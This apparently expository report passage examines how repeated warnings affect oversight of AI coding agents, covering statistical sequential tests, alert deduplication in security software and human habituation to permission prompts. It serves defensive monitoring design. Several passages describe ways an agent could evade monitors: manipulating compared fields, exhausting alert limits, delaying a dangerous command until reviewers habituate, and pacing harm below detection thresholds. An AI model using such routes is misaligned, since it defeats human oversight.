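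Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Jung and colleagues had no complete list of scanners, so they classed many computers as suspect for failing to connect to at least 80% of the addresses they tried. They then tested a detector that also relies on failures, and admit that the argument is "nearly circular". The 122 scanners that Bro found by counting addresses are a fairer test.

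The method scores only a remote computer's first connection to each address, and this is its most important detail for repeated warnings. It keeps a list of the addresses each computer has already tried and ignores further attempts to reach them. Without this rule, a mail server that tried one dead address four times would look like a scanner.

Jung and colleagues never state a reason for the rule outright, but they come close in two passages. They say that multiplying the ratios is valid only if the outcomes are independent, and that otherwise the calculation needs a joint probability. They also note that counting connection packets can cause many false positives when one computer sends several in the same failed attempt. Schechter and colleagues justify a similar rule on different grounds, that scans consist mostly of first contacts. The rule can also be justified statistically. A second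 attempt at a dead address will fail for almost anyone, so r1 and r0 are both close to 1 and the repeat adds almost no evidence.

The rule also misses scans of a single machine, because someone who tries every port on it contacts only one address and gets only one score. Jung and colleagues deliberately left such scans out of their study.

### Services that come and go

In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) tested threshold random walk on a less orderly network. They recorded two weeks of traffic on a university network with 156 addresses, where users could run whatever software they liked. With the standard settings for error rates, the method flagged 5,071 remote computers as scanners. At least 2,383 of those flags (47%) were false, because the computers had tried to reach only services that had existed at some point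 during the recording.

False flags usually occurred because a machine had left the network for a while. When somebody closes a laptop, everyone who tries to reach it gets a failure, whatever their intentions. The false flags amounted to only about 0.5% of the 479,000 remote computers that had tried to connect, so a 1% limit on false flags can hold even when nearly half of the flags are wrong.

Alsaleh and van Oorschot changed the method to keep a list of recently available services and ignore failures to reach them. When services stayed on the list for a week and the list had three days to fill beforehand, this removed an average of 77% of the false flags across ten settings. They also studied a more tightly managed network at another university, and their abstract reports reductions of 29% and 77% in the two datasets. It is unclear how they got the 29%. In their detailed results for the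 managed network, fewer than 1% of flags were false under a strict definition. Under a looser definition, the new method removed 94% of the false flags.

Another of their experiments tested a longer memory for failed connections. The version of threshold random walk built into Bro keeps a record of each failed connection for only half an hour, so a computer that retries the same dead address later is penalized again. Keeping the records for a day cut the share of flags known to be false from 47% to 19%. But the number of flagged computers fell from 5,071 to 57, and the number not known to be false fell from 2,688 to 46. Almost all of the flags therefore seem to have relied on counting repeated connections as new. Some of the lost flags may have been real scanners, but the checking method could only confirm that a computer was innocent, so nobody knows how many.

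### When copies enter the sum

The limit on false flags depends on a property of the scores. For a harmless agent, the factor by which each new result multiplies the likelihood ratio must average no more than 1, given everything that came before. With independent errors, a warning multiplies the ratio by 207.5 and has a 0.4% chance of occurring, while a quiet action multiplies it by 0.171 and has a 99.6% chance:

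0.004 × 207.5 + 0.996 × 0.171 = 0.83 + 0.17 = 1

A copy of an earlier warning is certain to arrive, so if the overseer scores it as new, the average factor is 207.5. If every result, including those without a warning, enters the sum k times, the sum is k times too large, and the guaranteed limit on false flags rises from 1/A to 1/A^(1/k), where A is the threshold before taking logarithms. With A at 9,900, scoring everything twice raises the limit from 0.01% to 1%, and scoring it three times raises it to nearly 5%.

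Repeats from a lasting cause create similar problems. In the earlier example with a few bad settings, a harmless agent that has just drawn a warning has a 23% chance of drawing another, so the average factor is about 47 instead of 1. In a bad setting, where the false-positive rate is 30%, Page's sum would flag a harmless agent after about 12 actions on average, compared with the 62,000 calculated for independent errors. The sum starts to climb for harmless agents once about a quarter of their actions draw warnings.

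Factories have long had the same trouble with control charts, which track measurements from a production line. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* reports that correlated data increase the number of false alarms on these charts.

The most accurate remedy is to make each score conditional on the past:

score = ln(P(result | harmful, everything so far) / P(result | harmless, everything so far))

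A copy then scores ln(1/1) = 0, and a genuine second warning scores ln(r1/r0). In the example with good and bad settings, the first warning adds 5.34, the second 1.30 and each later one about 1.02, so it takes five warnings in a row to reach 9.20, compared with two if they were independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also favours conditional distributions for monitoring language models. Estimating these distributions is limited by the same shortage of harmful cases as estimating r1.

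A cruder remedy is to discount repeats by a fixed amount. If harmless agents in a bad setting draw warnings on 30% of their actions, and quiet actions keep their usual score, a repeat can add at most 1.08, a fifth of the full score, without breaking the guarantee. Counting repeats at half value would still give them much too much weight in this case.

The simplest remedy is to score each distinct event once, as threshold random walk does. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes a monitor that models an agent's frustration. In one run, the modelled frustration rose and stayed high. A trigger that fired whenever the level was high fired on 25 of 32 actions, while one that fired only when the level crossed a threshold fired once. An overseer that added 5.34 for each of the 25 firings would reach 133 from what may be a single event.

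Scoring repeated warnings only once loses nothing if the repeats are copies, but if they are retries, it discards the agent's persistence, which may be the best evidence available. Measuring how quickly new events arrive keeps some of that evidence. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) still counted only first contacts, but used their timing as the evidence. With the settings in their main illustration, the test can't flag a computer before its seventh such contact, so a short burst of normal activity doesn't set it off.

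### Tests that remain valid whenever one stops

People who watch a monitor tend to check it often and act when the numbers look bad. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, and ordinary significance tests don't account for this. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect on systems in which one language model judges another's answers. In streams where nothing had changed, a common test recalculated over a moving window raised a false alarm in 75% of those from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

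An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids the problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines it as a quantity that is never negative and that, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when one decides to stop. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the agent is harmless. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, no strategy for betting or stopping makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars to at most α. With α set to 1%, the overseer flags the agent if the gambler's money reaches $100.

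The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process as long as each new factor averages 1 for a harmless agent. The overseer can therefore check the ratio after every action, and stop early or continue longer than planned, without breaking the limit on false flags. In *Who Drifted*, the e-process raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams and detected 97% of the changes in one dataset and between 83% and 100% in the other. A version of Page's method with a calibrated threshold also kept false alarms low, but it detected a slight increase in the judge's leniency only 8% of the time in the first dataset and 40% in the second.

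E-processes don't require independence, but they don't automatically correct for repeats. If the overseer scores a copy as new evidence, the bet is no longer fair and the guarantee fails, however carefully the overseer decides when to stop. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) requires that, without an attack, the chance of a bad event stay at or below a fixed reference rate at every task, whatever has happened before. An overseer with an average false-positive rate of 0.4% doesn't meet a reference rate of 0.4% if one false warning makes the next much more likely. It would have to use the rate from its worst setting, and if that rate is 30%, a warning adds only about 1.02.

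*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn the dependence between scores from data. It uses the scores from a verifier, a model that rates an agent's progress after each step, to test whether the agent is heading for a wrong answer. To account for the dependence, it trains a separate classifier for each step, which estimates the chance of success from all the scores so far. Bayes' rule converts that estimate into a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores. If a second low score usually follows the first whether or not the agent succeeds, the classifier can learn to give the second score little weight.

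An estimated ratio is only approximately an e-process, so the usual threshold of 1/α may allow too many false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues instead recorded the highest value the ratio reached in each successful calibration run, and chose a threshold that few of those runs exceeded. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the calibrated threshold can catch more, but that its guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of calibration data.

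Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. On one dataset, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of the failing runs but also flagged 60% of the successful ones, well over the limit. They tested for wrong answers and leave harmful behaviour to future work. A 40% limit would also be too high for most overseers. The researchers found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough, but the number needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. By their formula and their way of dividing the allowed error, a limit of 0.01% would take at least 128,000 harmless runs.

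Calibration data must also be free of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses an e-process to look for signs that a compromised server is secretly sending out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Its guarantee covers false alarms about changes that occur after a trusted calibration period. If the server was already compromised during that period, the theft would become part of the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour.

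Even a valid test lets a patient attacker do some harm undetected. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* considers an adversary that sees each outcome and adjusts its next move to avoid an alarm. Until the alarm sounds, the number of bad events above the reference rate can't exceed a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the planned number of tasks. Over 100 times as many tasks, the attacker can cause only about ten times as many extra bad events without setting off the alarm, so the longer it wants to continue, the lower its rate of undetected harm has to be.

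## What deduplication removes

Security and operations teams use deduplication to avoid counting the same event twice, and their software manuals describe what happens to a warning that matches an earlier one.

### Fields, windows and copies

Whoever sets up deduplication chooses which fields to compare, how long a match lasts and what to do with matching warnings. Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts*, part of the manual for a security product, describes a typical version. An analyst picks a few fields, such as the machine's name, and a time window, such as one hour. The first suspicious event creates an alert and starts the window. During that hour, any event with the same values in those fields joins that alert instead of creating its own. By default, closing the alert early ends the window, so the next event creates a new alert.

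The choice of time window can determine whether a problem is reported at all. Snort is an open-source program that checks network traffic for signs of attack. A rule that Sturges (2009) posted to its mailing list reports failed logins from one address only after the first 30 within 60 seconds. An attacker who tried 30 passwords a minute could make 43,200 guesses a day without triggering the rule.

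Duplicate deliveries are easy to handle because a copy adds no evidence about the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can message the customer's server when it raises an alert. If the server doesn't confirm receipt within a few seconds, OpenAI keeps trying for up to 72 hours. In rare cases, it delivers the same message twice. Each message has an identifier in its header that customers can use to discard duplicates. The alert has a separate ID, which customers use to look up its details, including the model response that it concerns.

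A customer can tell whether a message is a new alert or a repeat delivery of an earlier one, and can check whether two alerts concern the same response. Discarding alerts because they share a category would be much riskier, since, like Claude Code's identical notices, they may concern different acts.

### Forty-three warnings in an hour

Suppose a coding agent triggers 43 warnings between 10:00 and 11:00. Forty have identical text reporting an upload to an unlisted server. The other three, all before 10:30, report that the agent read a stored password, switched off a log and gave an outside account access to the code. The uploads speed up, with 2 in the first 15 minutes, then 5, 11 and 22 in the next three 15-minute periods. The first 30 go to one server and the last 10 to another, but the server's address appears only in each warning's details, which the deduplication rule doesn't compare.

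We can score the warnings using the method of Splunk, a company whose software searches logs for signs of attack. Splunk assigns points to each suspicious event and adds them up for each user or machine. One of its rules alerts an analyst when the total passes 100 within 24 hours. In an example from Splunk's *Generate risk notables using risk incident rules*, a total above 100 is medium risk, above 250 is high and above 500 is critical. If each of the agent's warnings is worth 20 points, the full total is 860.

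Splunk's *Removing redundant alerts with the dedup command* advises removing duplicates before calculating the total, so that each event counts only once. The command keeps the most recent of the matching events. If it matches warnings by agent and text, four remain, totaling 80 points. That is too low for an alert, so the reviewer isn't told about the uploads or the stolen password. Splunk's search saves the original total of 860 in a separate field, but the reviewer would see it only if something else prompted them to look.

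Snort's event filters can discard repeats in several ways. A "limit" filter logs the first few matches in each window and ignores the rest. A "threshold" filter logs only every nth match, such as every third. If every rule has a threshold of three an hour, Snort logs 13 of the 40 uploads and none of the other three warnings, because each occurred only once. This setting is bad for monitoring an agent that needs to read a password only once.

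Elastic would keep one upload alert, note that it represents 39 more, and show four alerts in all. The reviewer would learn how many there were, but the visible upload alert comes from the first upload and names only the first server. The count also leaves open how to score the alerts, since scoring each alert once gives 80 and multiplying by the count gives 860.

**Delaying the next notification.** Prometheus' Alertmanager collects alerts into groups. With the default settings in Prometheus' *Configuration*, it waits 30 seconds before sending the first message about a group, at least five minutes before reporting new alerts in that group, and four hours before repeating a message if the group has no new alerts. If all of the agent's alerts form one group and stay active, the reviewer gets up to four messages by about 10:35, when only about ten uploads have happened. The other 30 or so uploads,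 including all those to the second server, match an alert that is already open, so the next message isn't due until after 14:30.

Splunk's *Helpful Searches*, a practitioners' guide, describes a limit that lets each search add points only three times, or another number the user chooses. With a limit of three, three upload warnings and the three other warnings add up to 120 points, so the reviewer gets a medium alert. If a single search had produced all 43 warnings, the total would be 60 and the reviewer would get no alert.

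| Design | What the reviewer gets | Score | Number of uploads | Spacing and growth | Change of server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 43 warnings | 860 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Discard the repeat | Nothing | 80 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Keep one with a count | Four warnings and a count | 80 or 860 | Shown | Lost | Lost |
| Delay the next notification | Up to four messages | Unaffected | Lost | Lost | Lost |
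| Cap at three per search | One medium alert | 120 | Lost above three | Lost | Lost |

The last three columns describe the resulting notification or score. The reviewer may be able to recover the missing facts, depending on what the software did with the other 39 warnings. Splunk stores every event in an index separate from the alerts that analysts see, so a new search can recover them all. Elastic stresses that suppression groups events rather than ignoring them, but its alert view lists the suppressed events for only one type of rule. For the other types, it shows only the count.

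Prometheus keeps less, because its alert format has a start time and an end time but no count. According to Prometheus' *Sending alerts*, each new copy also replaces the previous copy's description, so after the switch the alert would name only the second server. Snort's filters hold back matching events before they reach the log. Mavis (2014), writing from Cisco, explained on the same mailing list that Snort includes a count of these events in its statistics. That count can't show which agent was responsible or when it acted.

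None of these scores is obviously right. In the earlier example with good and bad settings, a repeat was worth about a quarter of a first warning, and each later one about a fifth. If points follow the same proportions, the 40 uploads are worth about 170 points and the whole hour about 230. In that case, discarding repeats makes the total far too low, and counting them all in full makes it far too high. The cap comes closer, but it would give the same 120 points for three uploads as for 3,000, so an agent that has already made three could continue without raising its score.

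### Fields that match too much or too little

Adding the server's address to the compared fields would help in some of these designs. Alertmanager would treat the first upload to the second server as a new alert and report it within about five minutes. Elastic would show separate alerts and counts for the two servers. In Splunk, the deduplicated total would rise from 80 to 100, which still isn't above 100.

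Adding the time of each upload would make every warning unique, so the software would merge nothing. Splunk's *Deduplicate Notable Events* describes a less obvious version of this error, in which a team puts all the details of an event into its message, making the messages too specific to match. Prometheus can group alerts by all their labels, but its manual warns that this effectively turns grouping off and is unlikely to be what anyone wants unless alerts are rare.

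Matching warnings too broadly is more dangerous than matching them too narrowly, because distinct warnings are lost and there is no flood of repeats to reveal the problem. Snort's *README.thresholding* states that its filters track only the source or destination address and ignore ports. If one source attacked a web server and a database, and the same rule flagged both attacks, a filter that keeps one warning per source would keep only one of the two. In Splunk, one search may import warnings from another product that has hundreds of detection rules. If the deduplication compares only the search and the score, it can remove a warning about a new kind of attack as a duplicate of an old one.

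Missing data can have the same effect. Elastic lets users treat an empty field as a value, so two unrelated events can match because neither has a user name. The alternative is to create a separate alert for each event with a missing field. This produces more alerts but seems better for an overseer, because otherwise an agent that can keep a field out of the log can also get its warnings merged.

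Counts are also a poor way to judge whether two alerts are the same. Splunk's *Suppressing false positives using alert throttling* suggests a six-hour window and a list of fields to compare, including the number of sources and the number of attack techniques. If an alert about a machine rests on two sources and two techniques, a later alert about that machine would match it even if it rests on two different sources and two different techniques. Splunk also suggests comparing the text of the alerts to tell such cases apart, and cautions that throttling can hide events that point to a real threat.

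An agent that controls the fields a rule compares, such as file names, can decide whether its warnings match. An agent trying to stay below a score threshold would reuse the same name, and one trying to hide a particular warning among many others would change it each time. Fields that the overseer fills in, such as the agent's identity and the actual destination of the data, are harder to manipulate.

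### Why teams deduplicate anyway

Despite these losses, few security teams could manage without deduplication. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that failed to compromise anything, and 49% correctly detected activity that had a legitimate business reason. Much of that activity is probably routine, so the same alerts would recur day after day.

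Analysts in a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026) took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. If every alert took ten minutes, investigating 24,000 a day would require 500 people working eight-hour shifts. The security centre studied in *SherAgent* received thousands of raw alerts a day, and filtering and deduplication left hundreds that needed a person, which is still a lot of work but manageable for a team.

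*From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day across organisations and close to 1,000 for the largest, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. A team with 100 alerts a day has much less reason to accept the losses in the table. Deduplication also helps only with repeated alerts, and more than half of the alerts analysed in *SherAgent* had never occurred before.

Repeated warnings also hide the ones that differ, even from a reviewer who never tires. Suppose the reviewer in the example has time to read only ten of the 43 warnings and picks them at random. There is a 44% chance that all ten are about uploads, in which case the reviewer never learns of the password, the log or the outside account. If the duplicates are merged, only four warnings remain, and the reviewer has time to read them all.

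Without deduplication, scores become misleading too. If each warning adds 20 points, a harmless job that uploads 26 files to an unlisted server scores 520 and is rated a critical risk, while an agent that does five different dangerous things scores 100 and triggers no alert.

Some repeats come from the scoring itself. Splunk's rules add up points over a moving period, so an alert can fire again when old events drop out of that period, although the agent has done nothing new. Removing these repeats loses no information about the agent. One remedy in the practitioners' guide is to fire only if the latest event arrived within the past 70 minutes.

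### Fewer notifications, but all the evidence

One option is to deduplicate only the notifications, so that people would get a few messages and the overseer would still have all 43 warnings. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At an assumed two kilobytes per warning, even 134,000 warnings a day would take up only about 100 gigabytes a year.

Splunk stores all 43 warnings, but its deduplicated total is still 80 because the command removes the repeats before the software adds up the points. The system should instead calculate the score from every warning and remove duplicates only when deciding what to send. The score then needs a sensible weight for each repeat, which requires data on r1 and r0 that few teams have. Teams can also search the stored events for variety. Splunk recommends alerting when several kinds of data source flag the same user or machine, which might catch the agent in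 the example at 80 points. It also advises occasionally reviewing what stayed below the threshold.

A large store of old warnings is slow to search and awkward to copy between machines. One deduplication table in the practitioners' guide covers only the past seven days because it could otherwise grow too large. But some alerts in *SherAgent* recurred for longer, so a seven-day table would miss part of their history.

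Privacy may be a bigger obstacle to keeping full records than size. A full record of an agent's uploads can contain passwords and customer data, and keeping it creates another target for theft. Some customers have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, and their alerts may not include a reason. OpenAI warns that its alerts don't provide a complete audit history and tells customers to preserve the relevant records themselves. A customer who starts doing so only after the tenth alert has no evidence about the first nine.

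A compact summary avoids much of this loss. For the 40 uploads, the overseer could store the total, the times of the first and last, the number in each 15-minute period and the number sent to each server. These values, about ten in all, preserve every fact that the table marks as lost except the exact spacing. But somebody has to choose in advance what the summary contains. If it doesn't record which files the agent uploaded, nobody can tell later whether the agent sent the same file 40 times or a customer database in 40 parts.

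The notifications can also carry more information without becoming too numerous. *Thresholding Keywords*, in the manual for Suricata, a program similar to Snort, describes a filter that reports only the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and 32nd match, and so on. For the 40 uploads, the reviewer would get six messages. At a steady upload rate, each gap between messages would be twice as long as the one before. Here the gaps would stay between about 6 and 12 minutes, which would show that the agent was speeding up. Suricata offers this filter only within a single network connection, so an overseer would need its own version.

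Suricata can also count how many different ports a source has contacted. A similar count of the different servers an agent has contacted would rise from one to two at the 31st upload. Some Snort rules switch to a stricter response when traffic gets too heavy, and Snort's filters never suppress the first event after the switch, because a change of state matters to whoever is watching. An overseer could similarly send a message when there is a new destination or a sudden increase in speed, even if the window for suppressing repeats is still open.

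Sending fewer notifications doesn't have to mean refusing fewer actions either. When Suricata is set to block traffic, it blocks every packet that matches a rule, even if it raises no alert for that packet. A coding agent's overseer could likewise refuse all 40 uploads while telling the reviewer about six. The remaining risks would mostly be harm that the overseer flags but doesn't block, and a delay before a person notices that the agent is still trying.

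Any store or table of counts also has a limit, which an agent may be able to reach. When the memory for Snort's filters is full, Snort deletes the oldest count to make room for a new one. With a "limit" filter, the next repeat then looks new and Snort logs it again, so the only harm is an extra log entry. With a "threshold" filter, the count starts again from zero, and a persistent source may never reach the number that triggers a warning. Alertmanager has an optional limit on active alerts with the same name, above which it drops new ones and records only how many it dropped. An agent that could raise many trivial alerts under one name could reach that limit before doing something serious under the same name. Separate limits for each agent would prevent an agent from crowding out warnings about others, but it could still crowd out warnings about itself.

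## How people respond to repeated warnings

Sending a reviewer six messages instead of 40 helps only if the reviewer reads those six. Repetition can reduce attention in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Habituation and sensitization

Habituation happens when a response weakens because the same stimulus keeps coming back. People who move next to a railway line notice every train in the first week and few of them a month later. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repetition starts two independent processes in the nervous system. Habituation weakens the response, sensitization strengthens it, and together they produce the behaviour we see. Someone sensitized by a loud bang, for instance, may jump at the next small noise. So a repeated warning could get a stronger or weaker response, depending on which process dominates.

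Psychologists recognise habituation by a standard list of features, which Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies such a list to rewards, and several of the features matter for warnings. The response to a repeated stimulus falls towards a stable level and recovers at least partly after a break. If the repetition resumes after each break, the response falls faster each time. More frequent stimuli make the response fall faster, but also recover faster.

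Habituation is also fairly specific. Someone who no longer notices the trains will still notice a fire engine, although the weaker response can carry over to similar stimuli. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain this with a mental model. People unconsciously compare each new warning with their memory of earlier ones, and if the two are similar enough, they rely on the memory and look less closely. A warning that doesn't fit the memory gets fresh attention, which Vance and colleagues attribute to sensitization.

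Like deduplication software, people therefore have to determine what to compare, and they seem to rely heavily on appearance. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, who showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. If a coding agent's permission requests all look alike, a reviewer could easily mistake a request to delete a database for another request to list files.

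### Tiredness, overload and distrust

People may also respond less to warnings as the day goes on because they are tired, have too much to deal with at once, or have learned that the warnings are usually wrong. In principle, we can tell these causes apart by how people respond to an unfamiliar warning and by what restores their attention.

| Cause | Response to an unfamiliar warning | What should help |
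|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Close to normal | A break from the warning, or a new appearance |
| Tiredness | Also weak | Rest from the work |
| Overload | Also weak | Fewer demands at one time |
| Learned distrust | Weak if it seems to come from the same source | More accurate warnings |

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used the first of these differences to test for tiredness. They scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at pictures of security warnings and ordinary software. Each person saw 20 warnings and 20 software screens six times, mixed with 20 other software screens that appeared only once. Activity in areas that process images fell steadily over the six viewings. If tiredness had been the cause, the response to the new screens should have fallen too, but it stayed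 higher than the response to the last viewing of the repeated ones. This is good evidence of habituation, though the check would have been better if some of the new pictures had been warnings.

Warnings produced more activity than ordinary screens in some brain areas linked to arousal, but activity in those areas fell with repetition about as much for warnings as for ordinary screens. People habituated to the pictures even when they showed a threat. In two other areas, which are more active when the mind wanders, activity rose with repetition.

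Outside the laboratory, the four causes usually occur together. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of nurses who may hear 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false. The nurses described headaches, exhaustion, too much work, indifference to repeated alarms and loss of trust in the equipment. In one study, 93% said that alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms. Answers like these show that the problem is common, but they can't show which cause made a nurse ignore a particular alarm.

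"Alarm fatigue" and "alert fatigue" are loose terms that can cover all four. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning an explicit rule for deciding whether it is present. That review used the number of alerts as a substitute, which measures a suspected cause and assumes the effect. Ten of the reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. A high override rate could mean that clinicians ignore good advice or that they correctly reject bad advice.

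### Five days in a scanner and three weeks in an app store

The best evidence that habituation affects what people do about warnings comes from two experiments by Vance and colleagues. In the first, 15 people spent half an hour in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed in with other pictures, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half came in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

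People's eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Judging from the slopes that Vance and colleagues report, a night's break restored about half of the attention people had lost during the day, so they started each day slightly less attentive than the day before. Within a day, attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than attention to the fixed ones. Brain scans showed the same general pattern, but neither measure showed that changing a warning's appearance improved the overnight recovery.

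This experiment measured attention, but people can look at a warning less and still obey it. Someone who recognises a warning at a glance and always cancels doesn't need to read it again. The experiment was also highly artificial: participants saw 260 pictures a day, for three seconds each.

The second experiment therefore measured behaviour in more ordinary conditions. Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that someone else ran it. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install three apps on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or recording them through the microphone at any time. The 102 students included in the results saw 7,248 permission warnings, about 37% of which contained a forbidden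 permission.

At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and students whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so limiting warnings to a handful a day doesn't guarantee that people will keep reading them.

After a day or more without warnings, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about twice as high. That fits the overnight recovery in the first experiment, but the estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test.

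Installing a risky app had no bad consequences, so the students could also have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation but reply that it applied equally to both groups, yet the students with changing warnings remained much more careful. The reply is convincing for the 21-point gap between the groups, unless changing a warning's appearance also makes people slower to learn that ignoring it has no consequences. It doesn't explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing, which could be due to distrust, boredom or slower habituation.

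These warnings shared a format, but their text was rarely identical because each app asked for different permissions. The students with fixed warnings became worse at noticing a dangerous line in a familiar box. Developers have a similar task when they approve an agent's commands.

Vance and colleagues changed the appearance at random, so the students couldn't learn anything about the risk from a new look. An overseer could keep one look for routine requests and change it only when something important changes, such as the server that receives the data. Because people habituate to the specific look they have seen repeatedly, a new one could draw their attention to the warnings that need it. Vance and colleagues didn't test that design, and it would depend on the overseer recognising which changes are important.

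### A million reminders to clinicians

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a much larger study, suggests a different explanation. It used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and screening tests. They also received about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, but accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had little room to fall further.

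Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. For every five-point increase in the share of repeats, a clinician's acceptance rate was 10% lower, for example 18% instead of 20%. The share of repeats was about 17% for a clinician at the lower quartile and 35% for one at the upper quartile. On these figures, the clinician at the upper quartile would accept about a third fewer reminders.

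The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients and visits made no clear difference, so a heavy workload in itself doesn't seem to have been the problem.

If clinicians had gradually stopped noticing the reminders, acceptance of a new reminder should have started high and then fallen. Ancker and colleagues had enough data to check this for six new reminders. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, showed an early peak and a drop. Acceptance probably fell because more of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. For two other reminders, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

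Ancker and colleagues conclude that the clinicians were responding to how little they learned from the reminders. A clinician may learn something new from the first reminder that a patient is due for a test, but probably not from the third, since by then the clinician may know that the patient has refused the test or had it at another hospital. A clinician who receives many such reminders also has to spend effort finding the few useful ones.

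The figures on individual repeats fit this explanation, but they would also fit habit. Clinicians overrode 88% of later reminders about the same patient when they had overridden the first, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A run of overrides could occur because the patient had firmly refused or because the clinician always responds to the reminder the same way.

The evidence against habituation is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because it rests on six reminders and 46 clinicians. Clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and at least 93 different reminders were in use at any time. If people habituate to a format, as the students in the app store seem to have done, they would respond weakly to a new reminder in that format from its first day, and its acceptance rate would show no later decline. Ancker and colleagues mention that such heavy exposure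 may have hidden some effects. They also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which the response to new alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The study was also observational, so it can't show that repeats caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians with many repeats may have had patients who were sicker or more likely to refuse tests. Low acceptance may even have caused the repeats, since a reminder doesn't need to appear again once the patient gets the vaccine, but one the clinician ignores may reappear at the next visit. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to suppress repeats for a random half of the clinicians and compare how both groups responded to first reminders.

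Ancker and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an override was a mistake. They had more than a million reminders, too many to review individually, so they used repetition as a proxy for low information value. That is reasonable for vaccination reminders, but it could be badly wrong for an agent that keeps trying to send data to an unknown server, because the repetition may be the most informative part of the log.

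### Fifty permission prompts

Of these studies, Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the closest to overseeing an AI agent. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 requests, while the automated overseer's rate stayed flat. Overall, the 1,053 testers blocked 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and the overseer blocked 937 (89%).

The overseer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while the testers blocked only six that the overseer allowed. Adding a tester's review to the overseer's would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the overseer caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The commands that got past the overseer tended to be harder for people to spot too, so the two kinds of reviewer were not independent.

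A tester would have been less than a third as likely to stop an agent that saved its one dangerous command until after the 50th request as one that acted early. The agent wouldn't need to repeat anything suspicious, because a long series of ordinary requests would be enough.

We can't tell from the experiment why the testers got worse. They were probably habituated to the format, but they may also have been tired, and after dozens of harmless requests they had good reason to expect another. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early and late commands means comparing different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a 50th request, some of the difference may have existed from the start.

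Repetition within the session also explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, the testers missed about 83% of the commands. Perhaps they had brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, or didn't recognise the danger, or didn't care. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. They were also working in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better.

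Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the comparison, and chose to publish the result when it made the product the default. The gap of 75 percentage points shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but its exact size may not carry over to real work.

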